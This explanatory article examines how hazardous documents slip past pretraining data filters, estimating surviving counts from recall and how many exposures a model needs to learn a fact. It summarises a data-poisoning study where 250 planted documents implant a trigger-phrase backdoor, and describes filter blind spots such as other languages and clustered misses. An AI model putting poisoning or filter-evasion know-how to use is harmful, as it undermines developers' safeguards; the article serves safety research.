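# How Missed Hazardous Documents Undermine Pretraining Data Filtering

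## Filtering hazardous text before training, and what a missed document is

A large language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from web documents such as news stories, forum threads and scientific papers. Even a research model of modest size may train on 400 million documents, far more than any staff could read. Some of them bear on making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or on breaking into computer systems, and the model learns from these as it does from any other text. Pretraining data filtering is the practice of using software to find and remove such documents before training starts. A *missed document* is a hazardous document that the software mistakenly passes as harmless, so the model trains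 on it.

Developers could instead train on everything and then suppress the dangerous parts, either by teaching the model to refuse or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a subject. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which describes work at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) prefer filtering because unlearning tends to leave some of the material behind or damage other abilities. They worry that weapons information could help people with only basic technical training.

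The case is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls stringent filtering one of the most promising safeguards for them, since undoing it often takes much more computation than undoing a safeguard added later. In its own tests on protein models, however, the British institute found that the protection does not necessarily survive further training. Developers are using the approach anyway. The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the later training stages of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. A test version without these measures scored 90.5% at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the released model scored 81.0%. These two scores alone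 are not enough to determine how much of the remaining skill came from material the company missed and how much from ordinary programming knowledge.

### How a filter works

Running a machine-learning model over every document takes a lot of compute, so a filter often begins with a keyword search, which takes much less. The developer lists terms that rarely occur outside the hazardous field, and a program searches each document for them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for biological weapons text that sends any document with fewer than two listed terms straight into the training set, which covers about nine in ten documents. A classifier, usually a small language model trained on labelled examples, then scores each remaining document, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be hazardous. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen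 threshold and trains on what remains, often adding other text to keep the total the same.

The developer removes a document only if both the keyword list and the classifier flag it. The classifier checks only the documents that the keyword list flagged, so it can clear harmless documents flagged by mistake but can't catch hazardous ones that the keyword list missed.

Some invented numbers help with the vocabulary. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are truly hazardous, and the filter flags 2,000.

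| | Filter flags it (removed) | Filter passes it (kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous (1,000) | 900 true positives | 100 false negatives |
| Harmless (99,000) | 1,100 false positives | 97,900 true negatives |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. The 100 false negatives are the missed documents, and the 1,100 false positives are harmless documents that the developer discards. *Recall* is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the false negative rate. *Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, here 900 out of 2,000, or 45%.

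With a lower threshold, the filter removes documents on weaker suspicion. It might flag 8,000 documents, 980 of them hazardous. Recall rises to 98%, leaving only 20 hazardous documents in the data, but precision falls to about 12%, because the filter removes 5,920 more harmless documents to catch 80 more hazardous ones. With a higher threshold, the filter might flag just 800 documents, 720 of them hazardous. Precision is then 90%, but 280 hazardous documents stay in. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and only a better classifier improves the tradeoff between them. O'Brien and colleagues chose a very low threshold, 0.0105, for their classifier, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training. At 0.5 it removed 2%.

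Developers also know much less about how many hazardous documents a filter misses than about how many harmless ones it flags. They can estimate precision by checking a sample of the flagged documents, but to estimate recall on real web text they have to search the far larger set of passed documents for rare hazardous ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a safety classifier to choose documents for added commentary, not for removal, and set a low threshold to cover as much harmful text as possible. Its audit of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign, among them spam, safety data sheets and source code. All the audited documents came from above the threshold, so the audit gives no estimate of how many harmful documents lay below it.

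### Three ways hazardous text survives

Most simply, a filter misses a document when its classifier misjudges text of the kind the filter exists to catch. Classifiers tend to make this mistake when real documents look unlike the examples they learned from. O'Brien and colleagues' labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, and they feared that their classifier would not recognise the same knowledge in a lecture transcript or an exam, so they used a language model to rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the examples. Chen and colleagues met a similar problem when they added a classifier as a second step in their filter. It had done best on their artificial test documents, but it made the filter worse on real ones, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than a model with no filter. They suggest that real documents differ from the artificial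 ones, and that harm may be hard to define in the written instructions this classifier worked from.

Hazardous text can also sit inside an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its training pages were in English, but a few quoted a sentence or two of French, and the researchers could get basic French out of the trained model. A filter that judges whole documents could have kept French out only by discarding English pages over a line or two. If it kept those pages, an audit that counts documents would record no error, because the pages were in English. Rathi and Radford address this by scoring and removing individual tokens.

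A filter can apply its definition of hazardous text perfectly and still miss a hazardous document if the definition leaves out the document's subject. In experiments on removing medical text, Rathi and Radford took their definition mostly from the topics in medical exam questions; it includes virology and human physiology but excludes cosmetic surgery and animal behaviour. A deeper problem is that their classifier detects text *about* medicine, whereas the developer wants to remove text that makes the model *better at* medicine, some of which may not appear medical. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, make the same point about filtering in general, that even refined methods only estimate which data teach the unwanted subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list as unsolved whether dangerous capabilities can emerge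 from data that a filter has rightly approved.

Strictly speaking, only a misjudged document counts as a missed document and lowers recall. A filter with 100% recall on documents could still let the model learn from stray hazardous passages and from text on hazardous subjects that nobody thought to list.

### Facts and capabilities

A model may gain facts or capabilities from a document that survives filtering. A fact is a single item of information, such as the boiling point of a solvent. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Purifying a chemical by distillation is a capability. It draws on the boiling point and many other facts, a sense of the order of the steps, and some idea of what to do when a step goes wrong.

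So one missed document may teach a model a fact without restoring any capability worth worrying about. Rathi and Radford saw something like this gap in models trained on filtered text, which answered medical questions with medical words but almost always misused them. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The gap can also work against the developer, because a model that lacks only the facts can still read and reason, and can use the facts if someone supplies them. *Deep Ignorance*, an EleutherAI blog post on the work of O'Brien and colleagues, reports that a filtered model did little better than guessing on questions about biological hazards, but came close to an unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. It is therefore easier to count the documents that teach one fact than those that restore a capability, and the two counts may differ widely.

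### Measuring what is missing

Experimenters call the knowledge they want absent the *forget domain* and the knowledge they want to keep the *retain domain*. They usually measure both by loss, the model's prediction error on text it has not trained on:

loss = −(average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

The loss is about 3.0 if p is typically about 1 in 20, and about 2.0 if p is about 1 in 7. High *forget loss* means the knowledge is largely absent, and low *retain loss* means the rest remains.

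Raw losses are hard to compare because bringing a loss down from 10 to 9 takes far less data and computation than bringing it from 3 to 2, as Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They and others therefore restate a loss as an amount of training. They record how an unfiltered model's loss falls as training computation grows, find the point where it equals the filtered model's loss, and calculate what share of the full training computation the unfiltered model needed to reach that point. This share is the *compute ratio*, and its inverse is the *compute slowdown*.

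Suppose that an unfiltered model's loss on biology text falls in proportion to C^(−0.1), where C is computation, and ends at 2.5, while a filtered model's loss ends at 3.0. The unfiltered model reached 3.0 after using (2.5/3.0)^10, or about 16%, of its computation. The compute ratio is therefore 0.16 and the slowdown is about sixfold, although the losses differ by only 0.5. Rathi and Radford filtered medical documents from the training text of a model with 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and measured a slowdown of around 30-fold on medical text, meaning that the model predicted this text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents raised the slowdown to more than 7,000-fold. Figures from different papers do not convert exactly because their methods differ a little.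 Roland and colleagues follow a single unfiltered run through training, while Rathi and Radford compare finished models of several sizes.

All such figures have two limitations. Even a filter that misses nothing leaves the ratio above zero, because the model learns part of the forget domain from neighbouring text. When Roland and colleagues removed every story on certain topics from a set of children's stories, a model trained on the rest still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on stories about deadlines, one of the removed topics. Experiments therefore need a perfectly filtered model as the baseline for measuring the damage from missed documents. Loss is also an average over many tokens, so a document that supplied one crucial step of a dangerous procedure might barely change it.

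### Why the experiments remove Spanish, biology and medicine

Nearly all of these experiments remove a harmless subject, such as medicine, rather than real weapons knowledge. Researchers must train many models from scratch to learn what a filter does, so the models have to be small, and small models cannot perform dangerous tasks even when trained on unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford give this as their reason for using medicine. Glarou and Jaggi follow them, and add that biology is close enough to medicine to show whether removing one damages a model's knowledge of the other. Researchers can also publish their data when the subject is harmless.

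Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, so they knew the correct label of every story. They could therefore leave an exact percentage of the Spanish stories unlabelled to simulate a faulty classifier. In a second experiment, they removed biology from Wikipedia using labels from a real classifier, which included its mistakes.

The stand-ins probably make filtering look easier than it is. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that weapons material is likely a far smaller share of the web. Medicine and biology are also whole fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and Casper and colleagues draw a similar contrast between entire sciences and niche scientific topics. Filtering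 out material on one class of pathogen may be closer to the niche case.

Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether these models will need ever more extensive filtering. How many missed documents does it take to restore a filtered capability, and does that number shrink as models grow? If no classifier can catch everything, can developers train models in a way that makes the missed documents matter less? One possible method is *parameter localization*, which gathers hazardous knowledge in parameters that developers can later delete.

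## From a classifier's recall to the number of documents that survive

Recall is a percentage, but a model learns from particular documents, so a developer needs to convert one into the other. Let N be the number of documents in the corpus, p the share of them that are hazardous, and r the filter's recall. The corpus contains N × p hazardous documents, and the filter misses a share 1 − r of them:

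expected number of surviving hazardous documents = N × p × (1 − r)

As an invented example, suppose a corpus has a billion documents and one in 100,000 is hazardous, for a total of 10,000 hazardous documents. A filter with 98% recall removes 9,800 of them and leaves 200, or about one document in every five million. At 99% recall, 100 would survive, and at 99.9%, only 10. Precision doesn't appear in the formula because discarding harmless text loses training data but doesn't change how many hazardous documents get past the filter.

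If r is the filter's true recall on this corpus, the formula holds regardless of which hazardous documents the filter misses, because it only restates the definition of recall. But it doesn't account for what the 200 missed documents contain. A model could learn a laboratory technique well from 200 descriptions of it, but may learn very little if each document describes a different technique.

### The calculation for a single fact

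Suppose that k documents state a certain fact, and that the filter misses each of them with probability 1 − r, independently of the others. On average k × (1 − r) of them survive. Suppose also that a model needs T exposures to learn the fact, where an exposure is one occasion in training on which the model sees text stating it. If the model reads each surviving document once, the fact is likely to return when

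k × (1 − r) > T, or equivalently k > T / (1 − r)

With T = 100 and 98% recall, the threshold is 100 / 0.02, or 5,000 documents. The 100 is a placeholder, since the actual value depends on the model and the fact.

Chance also plays a part, because the filter may miss a few more or a few less than the average. When misses are independent, the number of survivors follows a binomial distribution:

P(at least T survive) = Σ C(k, j) × (1 − r)^j × r^(k − j), summed from j = T to j = k

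Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j documents out of k, and each term is the probability that exactly j survive. At 98% recall and T = 100, the results are:

| Documents stating the fact | Average number that survive | Chance that at least 100 survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | effectively zero |
| 4,000 | 80 | 1.6% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 51% |
| 6,000 | 120 | 97% |

So a filter that misses documents at random blocks rare facts almost completely but does little to block widely repeated ones. In a fairly narrow range between them, the outcome depends on chance. The protection weakens quickly as T gets smaller. If a single exposure were enough (T = 1), a fact in 35 documents would have a 50% chance of getting through, and a fact in 150 documents would have a 95% chance.

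Most entities (people, places and other named things) are mentioned rarely in training data. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, about 13,000 entities had more than 1,000 linked mentions each, while more than three million had ten or fewer. The counts would be higher in commercial corpora, which are far larger, but a mention of a virus doesn't necessarily state any particular fact about it.

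A fact's frequency in the training data also predicts whether a model knows it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of that frequency and the chance that OLMo, an open language model, recalled the fact correctly. If a classifier with 98% recall misses hazardous documents at random, filtering divides the frequency of every fact in them by 50. This lowers the logarithm of each frequency by the same amount, so the facts that were most common before filtering are still the most common after it.

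Lawyers do similar arithmetic, but their aim is to find facts rather than remove them. Parties to US lawsuits must search their files for relevant documents, and Roitblat (2021), in *FOMO*, asked how often the documents a search misses contain a fact absent from the ones it finds. In one example, a search with 80% recall finds 100,000 relevant documents and misses 25,000. A fact that appears in none of the 100,000 is probably very rare, and Roitblat puts the chance that the missed documents contain a new fact at under 3%. In a test on 1,676 short messages covering 100 topics, a classifier missed 318 messages, but the ones it found covered every topic.

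If a classifier misses documents at random, the missed documents are like a small sample of the removed ones and repeat their most common facts. A lawyer can therefore conclude that the missed documents hardly matter, but for a developer those facts are a problem because they stay in the training data.

This pattern would still help the developer if dangerous procedures depend on obscure details. A model that has recovered the common facts may still fail because it lacks a rare one, unless it can infer the missing fact.

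### Copies, languages and formats

A classifier gives identical texts identical scores, so it misses either all the copies of a document or none of them. Compared with missing documents at random, this leaves the average number of surviving documents unchanged but makes extreme outcomes much more likely.

The fact in 1,000 documents had effectively no chance of reaching 100 exposures. But if those documents are ten texts with 100 copies each, one mistake lets through all 100 copies of a text. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Duplication lowers the chance for common facts. If 6,000 documents consist of 60 texts with 100 copies each, the chance of reaching 100 exposures falls from 97% to 70%, because the filter sometimes catches all 60 texts.

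Developers usually remove copies before training. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a corpus in which about 17% of documents were exact duplicates. The developers deleted these, then grouped the remaining near-duplicates and kept one document from each group. This process might not remove ten differently worded news articles about the same scientific paper, and a classifier that misjudges one of them may well misjudge the others.

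Misses can also cluster in whole subjects, languages or formats. In the illustration above, 200 of 10,000 hazardous documents survived. Suppose all 200 are forum posts about one procedure, in a language the classifier handles poorly, and the filter catches everything else. Its overall recall is still 98%, but its recall for that procedure is zero. A fact in all 200 posts gets 200 exposures, twice the number needed for the model to learn it, although the random-miss calculation put the threshold at 5,000 documents. A developer would do better to estimate recall and add up the survivors separately for each group of documents.

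Language is a plausible weak point for filters. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, filtered toxic text in nine languages but not in less common ones. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) searched more than half of Apertus's training data for the names of chemicals linked to weapons. Most matches were for everyday substances such as glycerine, but rare terms tied unmistakably to making chemical weapons also appeared in substantial numbers outside English. The researchers conclude that developers need to curate data in many languages. Their counts don't show how many of the matching documents contain usable instructions.

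A little evidence suggests that clustering need not be severe. Roitblat repeated the legal test with a method that selects the likeliest documents first. This could have favoured some topics over others, but Roitblat found no effect on the spread of topics. However, all the messages were short social-media statements of one general kind, so the test challenged the classifier far less than a web corpus would.

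Experiments on filtering rarely include clustered misses. Rathi and Radford simulate a worse classifier by flipping labels at random, which produces the independent errors that the binomial formula assumes. Glarou and Jaggi list missed subdomains among the effects their experiments leave unresolved. Missed subdomains also matter for parameter localization, which relies on labelled examples of a subject to draw in the unlabelled ones.

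### Repeated passes over the data

The threshold of 5,000 documents also applies only if the model trains on each document once. If it trains on each one E times, every surviving document counts E times, and the threshold falls to T / (E × (1 − r)). With ten passes, it falls to 500 documents. This formula probably overstates the effect of repetition, because it counts a tenth pass over one document as equal to a first pass over a new one.

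Filtering can itself cause some repetition. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, which took slightly more than one pass through the smaller filtered dataset. For one of their filters, they also replaced the documents removed in the last phase of training with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of scientific text steady. Any hazardous documents the classifier missed would also be in this approved group, so this kind of replacement could bring more of them into training.

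Developers also repeat text deliberately to improve a model. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual web corpus whose developers removed duplicates and then assigned each document a number of repetitions, up to ten, giving the most to documents from the groups that did best in their quality checks. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found that about 68% of the documents in one high-quality European portion of the Apertus data were duplicates, most of them with up to eight copies. A well-written scientific document that a hazard filter misses could easily be one that a developer chooses to repeat.

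### Count or share

At a fixed recall, more hazardous documents survive filtering in a larger corpus, but they don't make up a larger share of it. If the billion-document corpus grows to ten billion with the same mix of text, 2,000 hazardous documents survive instead of 200, which is still about one in five million. Whether this makes the model more likely to learn the hazardous material depends on whether the number of hazardous documents or their share of the corpus affects learning.

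The best evidence that the number of documents matters, rather than their share of the training data, comes from deliberate data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet they worked about equally well in both.

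Unlike a fact about biology, however, a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the data and sets off a simple behaviour. The researchers also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect of a different trigger, which made a model switch to German. The timing of the surviving documents in training may therefore matter as well as their number.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a case where the count alone poorly predicted what a model learned. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, they trained a 70-million-parameter model on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies, which made up a fifth of the training data. The model could recall almost nothing from the biographies even after seeing each one about 3,000 times, but it learned them when their share of the data was high enough.

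Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model can store only so much, and training favours whatever reduces the average loss most, so the model doesn't learn facts that appear too rarely relative to everything else. Larger models have more room and can learn rarer facts. In the experiments, the minimum frequency needed to learn a fact fell roughly in proportion to 1 / M^1.15, where M is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

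These two results are roughly consistent. When a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times more text, as Souly and colleagues did, the frequency at which a fact must appear for the model to learn it falls by a factor of about 14. The required number of exposures therefore falls by only about 30%, which is close to constant. This calculation is rough because it applies a law from one kind of experiment to another, but it suggests that a developer who scales up the model and the corpus together should track the number of hazardous documents that survive filtering. To keep that number at 200 in a corpus of ten billion documents, the filter would need a recall of 99.8% instead of 98%.

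Gu and colleagues also found that a model can learn more from a given amount of text when the text covers fewer facts. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers discarded half of them and repeated the rest more often, its accuracy rose to 37%. Clustered misses similarly concentrate the surviving text on a few subjects, which is another reason to expect them to do more harm than the same number of scattered misses.

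### Why recall is hard to measure

All these calculations need a value for r. One way to estimate it is to run the filter on a labeled test set. In O'Brien and colleagues' test set, about 36% of the documents were hazardous, a far higher proportion than on the web. That doesn't distort recall by itself, because recall is measured only on the hazardous documents. But the estimate could still be wrong, because the hazardous documents in the test set may not resemble those in the corpus.

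Of the 10,809 hazardous documents in that test set, 2,444 were scientific papers and 7,338 were rewritten versions of papers. Only 1,027 came from the web, and the researchers took all of these from documents their keyword list had already flagged, so the list couldn't miss any of them. Adding them raised its measured recall from 98.0% to 98.2%, almost exactly the increase expected from 1,027 guaranteed detections. The test couldn't measure how many hazardous web pages contain too few of the listed terms to be flagged.

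The other way is to check a random sample of what the filter passed, and the *rule of three* gives the sample size needed. If none of the n documents checked is hazardous, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is the rate x at which a sample of n documents would contain no hazardous ones just 5% of the time. Solving (1 − x)^n = 0.05 gives x ≈ 3/n when n is large.

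In the billion-document example, suppose an inspector checks 10,000 passed documents and finds no hazardous ones. The upper limit on the hazardous share is then 3 in 10,000, or about 300,000 surviving hazardous documents. Since the filter caught 9,800, its recall could be as low as 3%. To bring the limit down to 200 survivors, the inspector would need a clean sample of 15 million documents. At a minute each, that is about 125 years of full-time work. And if 200 hazardous documents had survived, a sample of that size would contain three of them on average, so it probably wouldn't be clean.

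*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers who use the same rule, advises them to ask how thorough the search for harm was. The advice applies here too, because a language model could read 15 million documents but might miss the same unusual ones the classifier did.

Small samples can also make a poor filter look perfect. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, considers a search that returns 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. Its true recall is 25%. Checking a sample of 100 documents from each group gives an average estimate of 31%. About one time in 20, the sample of documents left behind will contain nothing relevant, and the estimated recall will be 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own systems a reason to keep their samples small.

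Developers could make better use of an inspector's time by sampling more heavily from the documents most likely to be hazardous, such as those that scored just below the classifier's threshold. They would find borderline mistakes, but few of the hazardous documents that the classifier scored far below the threshold or never scored.

Researchers who audit training data face the same problem. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, used language models to look for extremist text in 200,000 documents from Dolma, the corpus behind OLMo. They found no convincing way to check for missed documents, because so few of the discarded ones were likely to be extremist. They present their result as a lower bound.

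Their figures do allow a partial check on recall, because they ran several classifiers on the same documents. Using the broadest definition of extremism, one classifier found 280 documents that a separate model confirmed as extremist, and another classifier found only 217. If the confirmations are right, the second classifier's recall was at most 78%. The comparison can't set a lower limit on recall, because all the classifiers may have missed the same documents.

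## How many exposures a model needs to learn a fact

The calculation for a single fact used 100 as a placeholder for T, the number of exposures a model needs to learn the fact. Researchers can estimate the real number in two ways. They can invent facts, insert them into the training data a set number of times and test the finished model, so that the exposure counts are exact. They can also count how often real facts occur in a corpus and compare the counts with what a model knows, which shows how models learn from text that people wrote.

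### Invented facts

The most direct count comes from Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They made up 2,048 facts, each about one attribute of an invented thing. For example, a spice called Arqous comes from celery stalks. For each fact, they used a language model to write 200 to 300 texts of about 20 tokens each, in the style of blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They inserted these texts at different rates into the pretraining data of 360-million-parameter models, then tested each fact with five multiple-choice questions that never appeared in training. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

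The models scored around chance on facts they had never seen. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, fastest up to about 300, and flattened near 1,000. If T is 300 instead of 100, the threshold at 98% recall rises from 5,000 to 15,000 documents.

But a curve like this has no clear threshold, so choosing T means choosing how much accuracy to tolerate. Suppose the gain in accuracy were exactly proportional to ln(1 + n) for n exposures, up to 1,000. Then 100 exposures would give 67% of the full gain, and 20 would give 44%. A filter with 98% recall would cut 1,000 exposures to 20, which would remove only 56% of the gain. The measured curve only resembles a logarithm, so these percentages are rough, but they show why the first few missed documents could matter more than later ones.

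The language of the exposures also matters. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of English and Arabic, and found that an exposure in one language improved accuracy in the other by only 0.9% as much as an exposure in that other language did. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters. If a filter misses 200 forum posts in a language it handles poorly, a small model may therefore reveal little of their content in English. This is weak protection, because a user can ask in the language of the posts and translate the answer.

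### Real facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted, for each trivia question, the pretraining documents that mentioned both the question's main entity and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

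Models might do worse on rare facts because those facts are harder, so the researchers also tested whether seeing the documents caused the model to learn the facts. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, deleted all the matching documents for a sample of questions, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents but barely changed on questions with few, which the original model mostly couldn't answer either. In effect, the deletion was a filter with high recall and poor precision, which suppressed the chosen facts but removed about 30% of the corpus.

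In a smaller but more closely controlled study, *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models, with 172 million to 432 million parameters, on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted the sentences that mentioned both entities in each fact, then tested the models by having them choose the right answer from a list. The models were right 79% to 89% of the time on facts with at least 1,024 matching sentences, and 26% to 33% of the time on all other facts, including those with no matches.

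The researchers also fitted a curve to the results:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of matching sentences, and α, which ranged from 0.084 to 0.120, measures how efficiently a model learns. For the most efficient model, the curve predicts a score of 12% with no matches, 34% with ten, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in matches adds roughly the same amount to the score, much as in the experiment with invented facts. However, the curve is too low for common facts, since this model scored 85% on facts with 1,024 or more matches.

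*LMEnt* also trained models on Wikipedia but used a harder test, which required them to complete a sentence with the right answer. They correctly answered about 66% of the questions whose two entities often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions, most of which concerned rare facts.

### Forgetting between exposures

Models also lose facts during training. *LMEnt* tested a model with a billion parameters every 20,000 training steps (updates of the parameters). The model learned some facts it had seen only one to ten times since the last test, and forgot some it had seen more than 1,000 times. A fact's frequency therefore doesn't fully determine whether a model knows it at a given moment.

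Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this loss after individual exposures. They continued training partly trained OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters, adding 120 invented passages to the data, including one about a government on Mars. Forty passages appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in identical wording, and 40 appeared ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between exposures. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct endings of test sentences.

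Each exposure raised the probability almost at once, and it then declined until the next exposure. After the last one, the share of the total gain that remained, R, followed a simple rule:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are numbers of steps since the peak, and a is the rate of forgetting. The model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting is fast at first and then slow. The model learns a fact if new exposures arrive before the gains from earlier ones have faded.

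Chang and colleagues infer that there is a *learnability threshold*, a gap between exposures long enough for the model to forget everything it learned from one before it sees the next. If exposures are further apart than this, more training wouldn't help, because the gains would never add up. The researchers estimated the threshold by extending their fitted lines, not by observing complete forgetting. The threshold also depends on how the developer trains the model. When they cut the text in each training step to a sixteenth, the estimated threshold, measured in tokens, became dozens of times shorter.

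Filtering lengthens the gaps between exposures as well as reducing their number, which matters if such a threshold exists. A filter with 98% recall makes the average gap 50 times longer. In the example where 200 hazardous documents remain among a billion, one appears about every five million documents. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is a gap of five billion tokens, compared with about 420 million in the OLMo experiment. The poisoning experiments discussed below offer some evidence on whether a large model could still learn across such a gap.

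### Competition for space

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, also arrived at a figure of 1,000 exposures, but they were asking how much a model can store. They trained models with up to half a billion parameters only on invented biographies. The models stored about one bit of information per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact and about two bits, apparently their limit, after 1,000. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of such estimates at two to four bits per parameter.

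So it took 1,000 exposures to fill a model with facts. A developer who filters hazardous text has a different concern, because hazardous facts would take up only a tiny part of a model's capacity, though they would still compete with everything else in the corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this competition by drawing seven-eighths of the training tokens from biographies of 100 million other people. Compared with a model that had 100 exposures without the added biographies, models trained on this mix stored a twentieth as much about the original people after 100 exposures, a third as much after 300, and about three-quarters as much after 1,000.

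Adding a special marker, similar to a website's name, to the start of each original biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold. The models apparently learned to prioritize storing the marked text. If the same happens on the web, a model may learn more from missed documents that share one recognizable source than from the same number scattered across many sources.

The minimum share that Gu and colleagues found for learning biographies reflects an even stronger form of this competition. As they lowered the share, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy rose in proportion at first, then at least exponentially, so training for longer was a poor substitute for a larger share. They also found signs of thresholds for real facts. Using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency, they estimated how popular a fact had to be before models in the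 Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families could reliably recall it. Within each family, this popularity threshold was generally lower for larger models.

Differences in model size and in how often facts appeared may explain the apparent conflict between such thresholds and the smooth curve that Gaber and colleagues found. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 3,000 exposures, while a 360-million-parameter model learned most of what it could from 300. The smaller model trained on 512 billion tokens, so each biography appeared only about once every 170 million tokens. The larger one trained on about seven billion tokens, so a fact with 1,000 exposures appeared about once every seven million tokens, more than 20 times as often.

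Average accuracy can also rise smoothly when individual facts have sharp thresholds. If some facts are easier to learn than others, their thresholds may differ, and the average will rise gradually as more facts pass theirs. Gu and colleagues expect something like this in real text, which mixes simple facts with complex ideas. If so, a few documents missed by a developer's filter would fully restore the model's knowledge of some facts and leave others unknown, rather than slightly improving its knowledge of every fact.

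### Why the counts disagree

The studies differ in what they count as an exposure and in how they test the model.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | What counts as an exposure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million | A short text that states or implies the fact | Choose from four options | Fastest gains up to about 300 exposures, flat near 1,000 |
| Christoph and colleagues | 172–432 million | A sentence with both entities | Choose from a list | 26–33% below 1,024 exposures, 79–89% above |
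| *LMEnt* | 170 million–1 billion | A passage that mentions both entities | Complete a sentence | 66% on frequent pairs, 7.4% overall |
| Kandpal and colleagues | Up to 176 billion | A document with both entities | Answer a trivia question | 25% at about 10 exposures, over 55% at about 10,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Up to 0.5 billion | A biography that states the fact | Information stored | About half of capacity at 100 exposures, all of it at 1,000 |
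| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | A biography that states the fact | Complete a sentence | Near zero after 3,000 exposures, at a 20% share |

Studies of real text overcount exposures, because a document can mention two entities without saying how they are related. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of their matching documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. At that rate, the 10,000 documents BLOOM needed to get just over half the answers right included only about 3,300 useful ones. Gaber and colleagues suggest that overcounting may explain why models seem to learn so slowly from real text, though a threefold correction doesn't fully account for it.

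How a document refers to things may also matter. In *LMEnt*, the model did better on common facts when more of the passages named both entities instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the team". This is only a correlation, but if naming the entities does help, a model would learn less from a missed document that keeps referring to "the agent" or "the compound" than from one that repeats the name.

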